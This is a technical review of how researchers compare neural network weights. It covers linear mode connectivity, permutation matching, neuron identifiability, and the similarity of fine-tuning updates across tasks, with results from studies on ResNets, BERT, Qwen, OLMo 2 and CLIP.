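The usual test of a match between two networks is whether averaging their weights gives a network that performs well. More generally, one measures the loss along the straight line between them, (1 − λ)Θ_A + λπ(Θ_B) for λ from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the mean loss of its two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

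Without matching, independently trained networks usually have a large barrier between them. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), linear connectivity typically fails on the raw weights but often appears after accounting for symmetries. With matching, Ainsworth and colleagues reduced the barrier to zero for simple networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and for wide ResNets, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On ImageNet, which has many more classes and larger images, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

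ResNets of the standard width still had a loss barrier between them on CIFAR-10 after matching, but the barrier shrank to zero as the networks got wider. Matching also failed on networks from early in training. In the thin networks, the algorithm may have missed a good reordering, or there may be none because the units don't correspond one to one. There are too many possible orders to check them all, so a failed search doesn't show which explanation is right. Ainsworth and colleagues did construct a pair of solutions that no reordering connects, though ordinary training is unlikely to find them.

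In another experiment, closer to the question of subtasks, they trained two networks on different parts of CIFAR-100. One network received 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second network received the rest. After matching, the network made by averaging their weights had a lower loss on the combined test data than either original, though not a higher accuracy. It performed worse than a network trained on all the data. So matching can work for networks trained on quite different mixtures of examples, but here both training sets included every class.

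*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that matching reduced the barrier at every width, but that in sufficiently wide networks the barrier was nearly zero even without matching, once the averaged network's confidence was recalibrated. A wide enough network may have room for both sets of features at reduced strength. If so, a zero barrier after matching is weak evidence that the two networks learned the same units in a different order.

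Later methods extend matching to more than two networks. Git Re-Basin has a version that repeatedly matches one network to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that the average of unmatched networks tends to perform badly and so makes a poor target, and it merges the networks in pairs instead. C²M³ maps all the networks into one shared space, so none of them has to be the reference. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes it as cycle-consistent, meaning that following the matches from networks A to B to C and back to A returns every unit to itself.

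Tests on language models have so far been small. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), for example, includes connectivity tests on 12-layer GPT-2 and Llama architectures.

### Making the units identifiable

One could also try to prevent the problem by building networks whose hidden units are not interchangeable. A common way is to fix some of each unit's incoming weights at random values, use the same values in every run, and train only the rest. Since each unit has its own fixed weights, swapping two units' trained weights changes the function the network computes.

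In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) found that removing reordering symmetries is often not enough for neuron identifiability, which means that separate runs assign the same feature to the same unit. When they fixed the chosen weights at zero, so that each unit lacked some connections, no exact reordering symmetry remained. But pairs of these networks trained on MNIST still had a high barrier between them, and matching reduced it about as well as in ordinary networks. With large fixed weights, simple networks became linearly connected without matching, and ResNets did to some degree.

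Bürgin and colleagues argue that symmetry depends on the data as well as the architecture. A unit with no connection to one pixel can often get the same information from neighbouring pixels. Any unit can then still take on any role, and training only weakly favours one assignment of roles over another. They measure how strongly training favours an assignment by the extra weight a network would need if two units exchanged roles.

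If the inputs vary in only *k* directions, only differences between the units' fixed weights along those directions matter, and in a layer with many units some pairs will be nearly identical. Bürgin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap between the closest pair that is proportional to √*k* · *m*^(−2/*k*), where *m* is the number of units. For 64 units, this factor is 0.02 when *k* = 2, 1.0 when *k* = 8 and 4.4 when *k* = 32.

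They tested the prediction by training networks with 64 units on artificial data. With weights halfway between those of two separately trained networks, accuracy was lower than that of the trained networks by 46.4 percentage points for *k* = 2, 15.7 points for *k* = 8, and 6.1 points for *k* = 32. Each figure is an average over only two pairs of networks, but the drop in accuracy shrinks sharply as *k* increases.

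The finding matters for ordinary networks too. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two pixels that are always equal in the data. A unit with incoming weights (1, 0) and a unit with incoming weights (0, 1) then respond identically to every image, but their cosine and their input overlap are both 0. No reordering or rescaling relates them, so matching the units wouldn't help. Bürgin and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the part of each unit's weights that lies in the subspace the data occupy. Here that subspace is the line *x*₁ = *x*₂, and both units' weights have the same projection onto it.

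Large fixed weights make units identifiable by restricting what each one can easily learn, which makes its role predictable. Bürgin and colleagues prove that this restriction also makes some functions hard to approximate.

### Sharing the early part of training

The most reliable way to get comparable weights is to let the networks share part of their training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) established this with an experiment they introduced in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random order of examples and random image distortions. Then they measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' weights, and treated a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

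Sharing only the random starting weights was usually not enough. Except for a small network trained on MNIST, copies that split at the very beginning had such a high barrier that the networks between them did no better than guessing. But the copies didn't have to share much training before the barrier disappeared:

| Network | Data | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
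| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained every pair of copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

A natural explanation is that early training determines what each unit will do, so unit 7 in one copy later corresponds to unit 7 in the other, and comparing the copies' weights entry by entry makes sense. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) likewise lists a shared early phase and matching by symmetry as the two settings in which researchers commonly see linear connectivity.

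Models fine-tuned from the same base share a very long phase of training, which is pretraining. Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model were linearly connected. This finding is the main justification for comparing weight updates directly, but it applies only when the models have the same base, which isn't always true of released models. Even then, some models with the same base are not linearly connected.

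### Are networks with different strategies connected?

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

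A model can do well on MNLI by relying on word overlap. It might predict that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat" because the sentences share most of their words. The diagnostic dataset HANS contains sentence pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair of models, using ordinary MNLI examples, and grouped the models by these barriers. They found two clusters, with low barriers within each and high barriers between them. The clusters had almost the same mean accuracy on MNLI, at 84.4% and 83.9%. On the HANS pairs, mean accuracy was 30.1% in the larger cluster and 9.6% in the smaller one, which had 12 models. Models in the smaller cluster seemed to treat sentences as unordered sets of words, while those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to syntax but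 still got most of the HANS pairs wrong.

Reordered units are probably not the cause. When Juneja and colleagues applied Git Re-Basin's matching methods to the models, the best ordering of the units was the original one.

Repeating the study on two other tasks gave weaker results. When the task was recognising duplicate questions, the models again formed two clusters, but the clusters' scores on the diagnostic dataset were close (0.436 and 0.424), and barriers were more closely related to performance on the ordinary test. On a grammar task, one of the 48 models was separated from the others, and it generalised better than they did.

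The plain distance between two models' weights separated the clusters about as well as the barriers did, so linear connectivity may not be the property that matters. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining, showed barriers of similar size without clear clusters. A barrier between two fine-tuned models therefore does not reliably show that they follow two recognisable strategies.

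Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled the strategies directly. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. For example, a network that identifies animals by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because only the first still performs well when the background changes. This defines similarity by what the networks respond to, so two mechanistically similar networks can still have different circuits.

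One experiment produced networks with different strategies by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with the box's position giving away the correct answer. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, and networks trained on the plain images ignored it. Loss rose along the straight line between the weights of the two types, even after their units were matched by activations. A curved path with low loss was easy to find, so only straight lines distinguished the strategies.

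The box-reliant networks were then fine-tuned on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, they generally stayed linearly connected to their earlier versions and continued to rely on the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier between the earlier and fine-tuned versions, and the fine-tuned networks ignored the box.

In one comparison, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without them. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the network classified 75.7% of box-free images correctly, but it still used the box when one was present. Its accuracy was only 23.6% when the box was in a random position, and when the experimenters kept the box but replaced the image behind it, the network gave the answer that the box indicated 83.4% of the time.

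Lubana and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier between the new network and the old one. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%, and the network followed the box only 8.75% of the time when the image changed. They take this as support for their view that a barrier goes with a change of mechanism. But the method also directly trains the network to give similar activations to images with and without boxes, and both parts of the method were important.

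### What a barrier implies

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks are not linearly connected, even after accounting for the symmetries of their architecture, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, but the evidence for larger networks is experimental. The condition about symmetries matters because swapping the units of a two-unit network can create a loss barrier between it and the original, even though both use the same mechanism. This condition is hard to confirm for large networks, which have too many possible reorderings of their units to check them all.

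Two networks can have no barrier between them and still use different mechanisms. For example, suppose a network outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ measures an animal's shape, *x*₂ measures its background, and the two always agree in the training data. Weights of (1, 0) use only the shape, and weights of (0, 1) use only the background. Every mixture on the line between them is also correct on the training data, so there is no barrier, but the two networks would disagree about a camel on a beach. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, though they expect them mainly when the two mechanisms are about equally complex. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that the absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism.

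Even networks that shared much of their training can differ more than the barrier between them indicates. In a preliminary study, *Flat oceans* (2026) copied small MNIST networks partway through training, then trained the copies on different orders of the same examples. On test images, loss and classification error stayed stable along the line between the copies' weights, while the outputs varied more visibly.

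## How much do weights overlap when no subtask is shared?

Two fine-tunes of one base model start with the same hidden units in the same order, so we can compare their updates entry by entry. But fine-tuning may favour certain directions whatever the data, so two updates could overlap even if their tasks have nothing in common. To interpret an overlap of 0.2 between an addition fine-tune and a multiplication fine-tune, we need to know how much either overlaps with a fine-tune on something unrelated, such as Python code.

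### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Altaf measured this with two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters) and SmolLM2-360M. Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of each model on four kinds of text:

- instructions with answers
- Wikipedia articles
- Python code
- the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each one in scrambled order

The scrambled articles keep the vocabulary and word frequencies but leave almost nothing else to learn. Every run used the same optimizer settings and made three passes over nearly two million tokens.

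To measure repeat-run similarity, Altaf repeated the first three runs on each model with a new random seed and a new sample of the same kind of data. The table shows the overlap of the 16 strongest output directions and the signed cosine, both averaged over the attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Pair of updates | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
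| Instructions, two runs | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia, two runs | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.080 | 0.329 |
| Code, two runs | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.083 | 0.337 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Instructions and scrambled text | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Wikipedia and scrambled text | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
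| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 | about 0 | about 0 |

On Qwen, updates from unrelated data overlap about five times as much as random subspaces do, so overlap above chance is not enough to show that following instructions and writing Python share a lot of circuitry. The overlap between unrelated runs is already about two-thirds of the way from chance to the repeat-run level, which makes any further increase from a shared subtask hard to detect. On SmolLM2 it is only about a quarter of the way, so the same measure can detect a shared subtask much more easily.

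The repeat runs also overlap by much less than 1. Two Qwen runs on the same kind of data overlap by only about 0.3, so an overlap of 0.3 between two different tasks would not be evidence that they use separate parts.

Instructions and Wikipedia articles aren't completely unrelated, since both are mostly English prose. The update from the scrambled text, which has no grammar, still overlaps with the instruction update by 0.17 on Qwen, compared with 0.22 for ordinary Wikipedia text. Most of the Wikipedia overlap therefore doesn't seem to require a shared skill in grammar.

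### Common directions without agreement

For the same pairs of unrelated runs on Qwen, the signed cosine is about 0.004, or almost zero. This is compatible with the measured overlap because the cosine is a stricter measure. Overlap measures whether two updates change a layer's output along the same directions. For the cosine to be high, they must also do so for the same inputs and with the same sign.

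Two updates can overlap completely and still have an average cosine near zero. Suppose they connect the same 16 input directions to the same 16 output directions, so both overlaps are 1, but each has its own random pattern of connections. The updates then behave like random vectors with 16 × 16 = 256 entries, so their cosine has a typical size of 1/√256, or about 0.06, and is negative as often as positive. Averaging over Qwen's 168 matrices reduces the typical size to about 0.005.

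Altaf concludes that unrelated fine-tunes overlap because they use directions common to fine-tuning in general. One candidate is a direction that makes common words more or less likely. For each layer's last feed-forward matrix in Qwen, Altaf took the update's strongest output direction and estimated how it would shift every token's probability. In late layers, this shift often correlated with the tokens' frequency in the training data. The average correlation over the last third of the network was 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instructions, 0.19 for code and 0.09 for Wikipedia. Random directions exceeded 0.19 about 5% of the time, so the code and Wikipedia averages are weak evidence. Altaf treats the result only as a pattern, but it shows how runs could share a direction without sharing what we would normally call a subtask.

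The cosines between updates from unrelated runs are tiny, but most are distinguishable from zero. If each update were the sum of a common part and a unique part, with all the parts orthogonal and the unique parts equal in size, the cosine would equal the common part's share of an update's squared norm. That share would be roughly 0.4% for two unrelated runs.

The cosine is harder to raise by accident than the overlap, but it too can reflect something other than a shared subtask. On Qwen, a run on Wikipedia and a run on scrambled Wikipedia have a cosine of 0.068, close to the 0.080 for two ordinary Wikipedia runs. The scrambled run used the same documents as the run it was compared with, while the two ordinary runs shared only 1% of their examples. Shared vocabulary and documents can therefore raise the cosine nearly as much as training on the same kind of text. On SmolLM2 the gap is larger,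 with a cosine of 0.100 for the scrambled comparison and 0.329 for the two ordinary runs.

Sharing training examples can greatly increase the overlap between two runs' weights. On each base, Altaf trained another code model for longer, using 97% of the examples from the first code run plus many new ones. On Qwen, its cosine with the first run was 0.448, compared with 0.083 for a repeat run that shared 6% of its examples. A comparison of two subtasks should therefore report how many training examples the runs share.

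### Preferences with half the labels swapped

Altaf also tested whether the measures could detect a signal present in one run but absent from another. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen, Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs, then ran a control on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half. The control used the same text for the same number of steps, but its labels contained no overall preference to learn.

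The DPO model favoured the preferred answer in 65% of about 190 new pairs, and a repeat run reached 74%. The control scored 51%, about chance. Yet the first DPO run's weight update overlapped almost as much with the control's (0.27) as with the repeat run's (0.28).

The overlap can't distinguish them because swapping a pair reverses the direction in which it pushes the weights, and an update and its negative span the same subspace. The signed cosine does better:

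| Pair of updates | Overlap | Signed cosine | Training pairs in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DPO run and repeat run | 0.28 | 0.084 | 16% |
| First DPO run and control | 0.27 | 0.040 | 100% |
| Repeat run and control | not reported | 0.001 | 16% |

The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows. The repeat run shares the same 16% of its training pairs with the first run and the control, so the amount of common text can't explain why its cosine is 0.084 with the first run and 0.001 with the control. The natural explanation is that the first and repeat runs were trained on labels that agree about which answers are better. The middle row is harder to interpret because the control used every pair from the first run and kept half of the labels. Altaf made only one control run, on one model, and does not treat the difference as a measurement of preference learning alone.

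### Updates with similar shapes

Some studies compare updates by how concentrated they are, without asking which directions they use. One measure is the stable rank, the total energy of an update divided by the energy of its strongest direction:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

This measure is 1 if the update has a single direction and equals the full rank if all the directions are equally strong. As a share of the full rank, it was 0.097 for instructions, 0.093 for Wikipedia and 0.094 for code on Qwen, compared with 0.436 for random matrices. On SmolLM2 the type of data made a clearer difference, but instructions fell between Wikipedia and code. Similar values for two updates are therefore weak evidence that training taught the model similar things. Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update on both models, and Altaf couldn't explain why.

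Whether an update looks random also depends on how we measure its rank. If we count every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest, the Qwen instruction update has 97% of the full rank and a random matrix has 99.6%. But the update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than the random matrix's. The measures differ because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The count treats all directions above the 1% threshold equally, while the stable rank depends mainly on the strongest.

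Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is superficial, partly because it barely changes the effective rank of a model's weights, another measure of how many directions a matrix uses. Altaf tested this argument against a random baseline by adding a random update, the same size as the real post-training update, to the base model Qwen3-0.6B. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 59.5% to about 4%. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13% and produced a working assistant. Any update of this size, useful or destructive, should therefore leave the effective rank nearly unchanged.

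### Rounding and wrong parents

Before comparing weight updates, one has to check that rounding hasn't distorted them. Many models store their weights in bf16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than 0.00003 rounds back to the old value. Altaf's learning rate was 0.00002, and with this type of optimizer a single step typically changes a weight by about that much or less. Rounding can therefore erase one step after another, even if they are all in the same direction.

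This happened in Altaf's first round of runs, which stored the weights in bf16. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the apparent update was an artefact of rounding. The final runs stored them in a 32-bit format, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

Rounding could also make two unrelated tasks appear to match closely if someone compares only which weights changed. The gaps between bf16 numbers grow with the size of the number, so rounding tends to keep the base model's largest weights from changing, and many of those weights would be the same in every fine-tune.

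Released models have this problem when their updates are small. OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, is available after each stage of post-training. Exactly zero entries make up 39% of the update from preference training and 52% of the update from reinforcement learning. Only 13% and 3% of the directions in these updates, respectively, are stronger than any that rounding alone produced in Altaf's simulation. Altaf draws no conclusions about preference training from these updates.

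Subtracting the wrong base model can give a matrix that is easily mistaken for a real update, as OLMo 2 shows. Its instruction-tuned checkpoint is unrelated to the main published base model, with a cosine of 0.00. That checkpoint's real parent appears to be one from late in pretraining, published less prominently, with which it has a cosine of 0.995. Yet subtracting the main base model gives a matrix with a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real update and far below the 0.336 of random matrices. The mistake is immediately visible in the cosine between the full weights, but not in any measure of shape.

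The same mistake would be much worse in a comparison of two fine-tunes. Suppose both have the same parent but unrelated updates, each about a tenth of the size of the weights, as in OLMo 2. If we subtract the wrong base from both, each difference contains the real parent minus the wrong base, which is far larger than either update, so the cosine between the two differences would be about 0.995.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

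In a much larger study, *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026) analysed more than 1,200 models and found common directions across hundreds of them. They make the more ambitious argument that networks with the same architecture converge on the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of their task, data or random start.

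Their method works on one layer at a time. For 500 LoRA modules of rank 16, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Take the 16 rows of each module's *A* matrix and stack them into one tall matrix with 8,000 rows.
2. Subtract the average row from every row, which is called centring.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition and keep the strongest directions, for instance enough to hold 90% of the variance.
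4. Describe each module by its coefficients along those directions.

They do the same for *B* and apply a similar procedure to full weight matrices. To test the directions, they rebuild a model from its coefficients and measure its performance. In the strongest tests, they fit the directions without using the model they later rebuild.

| Collection | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 LoRA modules for Mistral-7B | One pretrained base model | Score of 72.3 on nine left-out tasks, compared with 73.7 for the original modules |
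| About 500 vision transformers | Mostly pretrained, judging by their names | 87.8% accuracy for five left-out models, compared with 91.3% |
| 50 Llama 3 8B models | Pretrained | A few directions hold most of the variance |
| 177 GPT-2 models | Mostly pretrained | A few directions hold most of the variance |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | Random | 77.9% accuracy for left-out models, compared with 81.0% |
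| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Mostly random | Almost the same score for image quality |
| 20 generators of 3D shapes | Random | Average distance from the true shape rises from 0.051 to 0.087 |

The common directions can also help with new tasks. Kaushik and colleagues kept the directions fixed and trained only about 10,000 coefficients of a vision transformer, rather than its 86 million weights. The model reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% with full training.

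The study compared how quickly the variance falls off against a reference curve for models that learn unrelated directions. It also rebuilt LoRA modules from the next-strongest directions instead of the strongest, and performance was far worse. The score on left-out tasks was 55.8 when 50 LoRA modules were used to find the directions, 71.9 with 250, and 72.3 with 450, so adding modules beyond 250 made little difference.

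### How far the hypothesis reaches

Most of the 1,200 models come from collections that started from pretrained weights. The collections that Kaushik and colleagues describe as trained from scratch contain fewer than 50 models in total. This matters because models fine-tuned from the same base model have similar weights even before fine-tuning begins.

Centring removes only part of this resemblance. When the method analyses one side of a matrix, it subtracts a single average row, which leaves most of the base weights in place. When it analyses both sides, it subtracts the average matrix, which is close to the base weights for fine-tunes of one model, but adds it back when rebuilding a model. So in both cases, part of a rebuilt model's accuracy may come from the base weights. A harder baseline would find the directions from the base model alone and test how well they reproduce a new fine-tune.

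The LoRA result partly avoids this problem because the modules contain only changes to the base model. But the modules have rank 16, and most of the variance falls in 16 or fewer directions. The *A* matrices would also produce this pattern if all the runs had started from the same random *A*, since *A* tends to stay close to its starting value. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis describes the stored *A* and *B* rather than the update *BA*, which other pairs of matrices could also produce.

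The networks trained from scratch are a better test of universality, but the ResNet-50 test is very easy to pass. A convolutional layer contains many small grids of weights, called kernels, each connecting one input channel to one output channel. The method stacks a layer's kernels as separate rows of a matrix. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, so the common subspace can have at most nine dimensions. Most convolutional layers in ResNet-50 have 1 × 1 kernels, which are single numbers, so one direction reproduces them perfectly.

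Stacking kernels this way avoids the problem of reordered units, because the order of the rows doesn't affect the directions. It also leaves the directions with no information about which channels connect to which. That information is in each network's own coefficients and is needed to compare circuits. The experiment therefore provides evidence that nine independently trained networks use similar small spatial patterns, but it doesn't test whether they have similar circuits. The same applies to the StyleGAN2 experiment, because it also analyses kernels as small patterns.

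The 3D generators have ordinary weight matrices, but the reported reconstructions kept 95% of the variance. If a model was among those used to find the directions, keeping that much variance makes its reconstruction close to the original on average, whether or not the models have anything in common. The number of directions needed to reach 95% is informative when compared with the number that unrelated matrices would need.

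The theory in the paper does not settle the matter either, and Kaushik and colleagues call it conditional. Their main theorem assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and that training learns each task accurately. Apart from the errors in the individual models, the error in the estimated subspace then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* for *T* tasks. It also shrinks as the gap between the *k*-th direction and the next one grows. The theorem explains why more models give better directions, but it does not imply that a small common subspace exists. A second theorem shows that independently trained networks would agree on their directions if training always selected the strongest directions of each layer's input, but whether real networks behave this way is an open problem.

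Altaf's overlaps suggest a weaker kind of universality. If all updates shared the same 16 strongest directions, any two would overlap by 1. Unrelated updates on Qwen overlap by about 0.20, roughly the overlap expected between two random sets of 16 directions drawn from a common pool of 80 (16/80 = 0.20). A pool of 80 is small for matrices with hundreds of output dimensions, but large enough for tasks to use mostly different directions. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and Altaf's average mixes matrices of different widths.

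We would learn little about a particular pair of subtasks even from a fully universal subspace. If every task used the same directions, addition would overlap with multiplication exactly as much as with poetry. Any evidence that two subtasks share something other tasks don't would have to come from the coefficients. Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't yet say what the individual directions do.

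### Choosing what to subtract

The measured similarity of two models depends on which shared part of their weights is subtracted before comparing them. Suppose the weights of each fine-tuned model are the sum of the base weights *W*₀, a change *c* that every fine-tune makes, and a change *s* specific to its task. Comparing the full weights mostly compares *W*₀ with itself, which is why Altaf found cosine similarities of at least 0.99. Subtracting *W*₀ leaves *c* + *s*. Subtracting the average of many fine-tunes also removes most of *c*.

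Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, tested all three choices on a different problem. They trained a small network to look at one layer of an image model and predict which classes of image the model had been fine-tuned on. The small network doesn't receive the whole matrix *W*. It receives products such as *WU*, where the columns of *U* are test vectors that training selects. Shin and colleagues kept this method the same and changed only what they subtracted from *W*:

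| Image model | Nothing subtracted | Base weights subtracted | Learned reference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 92.4% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| MAE | 81.2% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| DINO | 77.9% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

The learned reference starts as the average weights of the fine-tuned models in the training set, and training then adjusts it to improve the predictions. It therefore doesn't require the original base model.

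Subtracting a reference adds no information here because it shifts every model's product *WU* by the same fixed amount, which the small network could in principle learn to undo. The improvement suggests that differences between tasks are easier to learn from when they aren't added to a large constant.

A cosine, however, depends on the choice of reference. If *M* fine-tunes have specific changes that are equally large and at right angles to one another, subtracting their average makes the cosine between any two of them −1/(*M* − 1). This is a harmless −0.002 for 500 models, but −1 for two, because they lie exactly opposite each other around their midpoint. Centring weights on their average therefore requires a large collection of models.

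Subtracting the average also requires a varied collection of models. If every model had learned to read digits, the average would contain the change for reading digits, and subtracting it would remove what the models shared. This helps a predictor that has to tell models apart, but it could remove the evidence needed to find shared circuitry. For finding shared circuitry, it is safer to subtract the correct base weights and use separate runs on unrelated data to estimate how much of the remaining similarity comes from fine-tuning in general.

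### Three baselines for an overlap

Suppose the addition and multiplication fine-tunes overlap by 0.25. The first baseline is the overlap between random subspaces of the same size. On either of Altaf's models, 0.25 is far above that baseline, which is enough to rule out pure noise.

The second baseline is a fine-tune of the same base model on unrelated data, and the third is a repeat run of each task. On Qwen, an overlap of 0.25 would be hard to interpret because it is just above the values for unrelated data (0.20 to 0.22) and just below those for repeat runs (0.26 to 0.32). On SmolLM2, the same overlap would be about twice that for unrelated data (0.12 to 0.13) but clearly below that for repeat runs (0.34 to 0.51). This would be reasonable evidence that the two updates share something beyond the general effects of fine-tuning, though it would not show what.

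The baseline runs should resemble the runs of interest in everything except the task, including the number of directions compared and the amount of training. A perfect match isn't always possible. Altaf's code runs used as many tokens as the instruction runs but took fewer than half as many steps, because the code files were longer. Training on code for as many steps as the instruction runs required more than twice as many tokens and produced a noticeably less concentrated update.

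Using several unrelated datasets also helps, since one of them may share a subtask with the task of interest. Each type of run needs several repeats too. Altaf repeated the main runs only once and did not repeat the others, and the published intervals describe variation between layers rather than between training runs. A gap of 0.03 on Qwen could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

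## Do fine-tunes on related tasks change the same parts of the weights?

Researchers began comparing the updates from different tasks because they wanted to add them together. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues introduced the term task vector for a weight update, Δᵢ = *W*ᵢ − *W*₀, and used sums and differences of task vectors to edit models without further training. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, give the general recipe:

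*W* = *W*₀ + λ(α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …)

Setting a task's α to 1 adds the task, setting it to −1 subtracts the task if the model should forget it, and λ controls the overall strength.

Adding task vectors works surprisingly well. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports results on eight image tasks for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The pretrained model averages 48.1% accuracy, and eight separate fine-tunes average 90.5%, each on its own task. Adding all eight task vectors to the pretrained weights gives a single model that averages 69.0%.

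A common explanation for why the updates hardly interfere is that they are nearly orthogonal. *Domain Arithmetic* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as finding that fine-tuning for different tasks often changes orthogonal subspaces, so the resulting abilities can be added together without interference. On this reading, a cosine near zero between two updates means that the two tasks' knowledge is in separate parts of the weights.

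A small cosine between two updates is weak evidence that they change different parts of the weights, because almost any two updates to a large matrix have one. It also doesn't rule out interference. Suppose one update is *uv*ᵀ and another is *tv*ᵀ, with *u* and *t* at right angles. Their cosine is 0, but whenever the first task's input has a component along *v*, the second update adds an unwanted multiple of *t* to the output. The second update leaves the matrix's output on the first task unchanged only if its input directions are at right angles to the first task's inputs to the matrix.

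The drop from 90.5% to 69.0% suggests that real updates interfere. Task arithmetic also helps much less when the fine-tunes have overlapping or conflicting aims. Hitit and colleagues merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of each of four language models and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Of the six merging methods, only simple addition reliably improved on the base model, usually by less than one percentage point.

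### Eight image tasks from one CLIP model

In November 2026, Xia measured how similar the updates for different image tasks are. The eight tasks all started from the same CLIP image encoder:

- MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers)
- GTSRB (traffic signs)
- EuroSAT (satellite images) and RESISC45 (aerial images)
- DTD (textures), Stanford Cars and SUN397 (scenes)

For each of the 28 pairs, Xia calculated the signed cosine and the overlap of the 16 strongest input directions, then averaged both over 53 weight matrices. The table shows a selection.

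| Pair | Overlap | Signed cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and SVHN | 0.338 | 0.214 |
| GTSRB and SVHN | 0.278 | 0.122 |
| EuroSAT and RESISC45 | 0.272 | 0.104 |
| MNIST and GTSRB | 0.241 | 0.109 |
| RESISC45 and SUN397 | 0.231 | 0.084 |
| DTD and SUN397 | 0.206 | 0.078 |
| EuroSAT and Cars | 0.144 | 0.068 |
| SVHN and Cars | 0.130 | 0.067 |
| MNIST and SUN397 | 0.130 | 0.069 |
| Mean of all 28 pairs | 0.179 | 0.083 |
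| Random matrices | 0.018 | 0 |

Every pair overlaps at least seven times as much as expected by chance, which is unsurprising because unrelated fine-tunes of language models also overlap heavily. The ranking is more informative, since the four pairs that overlap most are the ones most people would call related: two digit datasets, each of those datasets with traffic signs, and two datasets of images taken from above. General effects of fine-tuning can't easily explain why MNIST overlaps 2.6 times as much with SVHN as with SUN397.

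The cosines separate the related pairs even more clearly. The same four pairs have cosines above 0.1, and the other 24 all lie between 0.067 and 0.084. The baseline similarity across all pairs may have little to do with images. In a related calculation, after removing some of the directions that the tasks share, Xia found that the highest cosine was at least 0.96 in three of the 53 matrices: the token embedding, the text projection and a positional embedding. In the other 50, no cosine was above 0.097. If those three matrices changed in nearly the same way in every fine-tune, they would add about 0.055 to each pair's average cosine.

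MNIST and SVHN are the closest pair, but their updates overlap only partly. About 36% of the energy of MNIST's update lies in SVHN's 16 strongest input directions, compared with about 9% in SUN397's.

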